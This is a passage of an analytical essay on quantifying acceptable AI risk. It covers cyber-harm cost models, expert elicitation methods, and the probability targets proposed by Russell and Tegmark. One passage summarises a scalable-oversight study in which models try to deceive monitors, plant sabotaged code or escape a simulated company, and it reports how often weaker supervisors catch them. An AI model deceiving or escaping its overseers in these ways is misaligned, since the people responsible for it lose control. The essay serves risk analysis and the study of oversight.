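The proposal bases its limit on the companies' own. OpenAI's indicator is five times the 2024 pace of progress for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the normal pace over a year. Both can amount to a gain of 12 months, since three months at five times the trend produces 15 months of normal progress and a year at double the trend produces 24. The proposal adopts OpenAI's version because reaching it takes a more capable model, so a company with either limit has implicitly accepted it.

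Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before but still well short of the limit.

The two company limits are equivalent only in the gain a company has made when it reaches them. A developer that kept up three times the trend would gain two extra years of progress every year without ever reaching the common floor. The measurement is also rough, because the trend in the Mythos calculation comes from two earlier models, and a company could stay under the limit by delaying a release.

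### Inputs that the authors chose

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the attack volumes and success rates in their cyber figures so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion, and that they have no source for the exposure factors. Uncertainty about the baseline alone means that the permitted exposure could be anywhere from 0.7% to 7.4% of public access.

They also count only the extra attacks that AI makes possible. If AI also raised the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the total would rise by $16 billion. The figures leave out any benefit AI gives defenders, which would lower the total. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks in the first two rows of the table, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

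For attacks on large companies, one paper assumes that the 60% success rate from a simulation also applies to real networks. A second calculation in the paper multiplies estimates for each phase of an attack, many of them from an earlier study of ransomware, and gives a success rate of 8.4%. The paper calls this sevenfold gap an open question.

Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That conclusion still holds if just one or two of the inputs are wrong. With the lowest baseline and complete protection against the simpler attacks, the added harm would be about $3.7 billion. Also assuming the 8.4% success rate would reduce it to about $0.55 billion. That combination may be unlikely, but it shows that the conclusion depends on the inputs more than the paper suggests.

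The $1 billion limit is a more basic problem. It comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which applies it to damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, and its largest item is 1.92 million thefts of $10,000 each, all far below the legal figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the $1 billion only as a reference for scale. But they also classify ways of releasing a model as above or below an "acceptable-harm range", and California never said that $1 billion of damage was acceptable.

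Checking whether a developer had stayed within such a limit would also be hard, because an extra $1 billion is 0.2% of a baseline that researchers know only to within a factor of ten.

### How experts could supply the numbers

The cyber calculation takes its structure from a more laborious method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, which their team at SaferAI developed mainly for cyberattacks:

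1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose tests, usually benchmarks, that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how a given test result would change each quantity.
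6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

In the fifth step, experts assume that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would succeed at, for example, writing a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them.

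The simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm each time. From the resulting spread of outcomes, an analyst can estimate the chance that yearly damage will exceed a given sum, which a regulator could compare directly with a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues did not carry out the last two steps, but chose the values themselves and calculated a single figure.

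Completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts in both AI and the type of attack, and there are few such experts. Murray and colleagues therefore also use language models to simulate experts. In their tests, the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. When the researchers compared total expected harm, the simulated experts gave considerably higher estimates than the humans of how much strong models would help attackers.

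Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a field with plenty of data.

The method does not yet produce a figure for total risk. The scenarios need so much detail that analysts can cover only a sample, and they tend to select attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate the total when rare, extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. The underestimate is a serious limitation because policies on intolerable risk are mainly about such events. Even so, Jackson and colleagues count this work among the few publications that provide a foundation for modelling AI risk.

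One advantage of the method is that its predictions are much easier to disprove than a forecast of a "significant" increase. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and crime figures barely change, analysts know they need to revise the model.

### Naming an acceptable probability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, names the probability first and expects developers to prove that they can meet it. In a statement quoted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), he asked for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

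Russell gave the same figure for human extinction on 2 December 2025, in testimony before the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said the risk should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. In a newspaper interview that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he started from a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown and reasoned that the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, at one in 100 million to one in a billion.

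Russell's nuclear comparison depends on which standard he starts from. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites an American limit of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, which is a thousand times less strict than Russell's starting point. With that limit, his reasoning would allow a chance of extinction of one in 100,000 to one in a million each year. With eight billion people alive, even one in a million is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 80 under Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

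The asteroid comparison avoids this problem because it refers to a danger humanity already lives with. But people have little choice about asteroids, whereas companies create AI risk deliberately and profit from it, so some people would want a stricter limit for AI. Others might accept a looser one in return for medical advances.

Russell compared his target with much higher risk estimates from the industry. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* cites estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that other leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That ratio is right if a 10% risk is spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year.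 If the risk is spread over a decade, the ratio is about ten times higher. The quoted estimates do not include a period, so nobody can compare them exactly with a yearly limit.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of AI, but he has not proposed a maximum in the same way. He calls that probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first nuclear test might set off a runaway fusion reaction. Compton said he approved the test after putting the odds of this at slightly less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Compton's calculation is a precedent for the one Tegmark wants, but Tegmark has not adopted Compton's figure as a limit for AI.

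Tegmark's own estimate of the danger from highly advanced AI is 90%, PC Gamer reported. In the paper with Engels, he and his co-authors tried to measure one part of the problem, whether a weaker, trusted AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They calculated that if the stronger system were 400 points ahead on a general rating like the one used in chess, supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10% in finding sabotaged code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company.

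These figures suggest that supervision by weaker systems would be a poor safeguard on its own, but they do not measure the probability of a catastrophe. Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from actually escaping, and a company could combine supervision with other protections.

### A target that nobody can show they have met

The main objection to a target like Russell's is that no existing method could show that a developer had met it. With testing alone, it would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million. Running a million copies at once would reduce this to 300 years, but the results would not be independent because copies of the same model share the same flaws. Risk to the whole world also cannot be tested in parallel, since there is only one world to observe.

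Aircraft makers face a similar problem with their limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and they deal with it by analysing parts whose failure rates they know and adding backups. AI developers cannot yet do this because they do not understand how their models produce their behaviour. Russell agrees, saying in *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) that nothing companies currently do provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He added that guarantees do not seem possible for huge models trained on vast amounts of data, and that the approach may be "a dead end".

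Russell sees the objection as a reason to change the technology or hold it back, not to relax the limit. In a statement published on a US Senate website, he said developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Under that rule, a company that cannot estimate its risk would not be allowed to go ahead, and with current methods the target would in effect ban the most advanced systems.

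Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how much weight the high estimates deserve. If the true risk is near 10% over a century, the exact target hardly matters, because even a risk a thousand times lower would be one in a million per year, a hundred times above Russell's limit. But someone who considers the estimates baseless, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would see a ban on valuable work because of a danger nobody has shown to exist.

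A target could also apply only to systems that might plausibly escape control, leaving most AI products unaffected. Regulators would then need a capability threshold to decide which systems the target covers.

### The four parts

| Part of the test | Cyber calculation | Cyber trigger | Russell's target | Tegmark's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in countable units | Dollars of added damage | None; a completed test attack | Human extinction, or loss of control | Loss of control |
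| Maximum probability or frequency | None; a reference figure of $1 billion for expected harm | None | One in 100 million | None |
| Period and scope | One year; one model and one way of releasing it | No period; one model | One year; scope not clear | No period; highly advanced AI |
| Decision | None; it informs thresholds | Strengthen safeguards | Do not allow the system | Companies calculate the risk |

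Russell's target comes closest to quantifying an acceptable level of risk. Its main gap is that it is unclear whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. The harm also needs a tighter definition. Russell uses the same figure for extinction and for loss of control, but people might regain control of a system before it killed anyone.

The $1 billion reference and Russell's target can represent the same expected harm. A yearly chance of one in 100 million that eight billion people die equals 80 expected deaths a year, or $1 billion if each life counts as $12.5 million. But the $1 billion limit would allow 100,000 thefts of $10,000 every year, while Russell's would allow a remote chance of human extinction. Separate limits for different kinds of harm would distinguish these cases. Russell told NDTV in 2026 that he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk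 "for each type of consequence".
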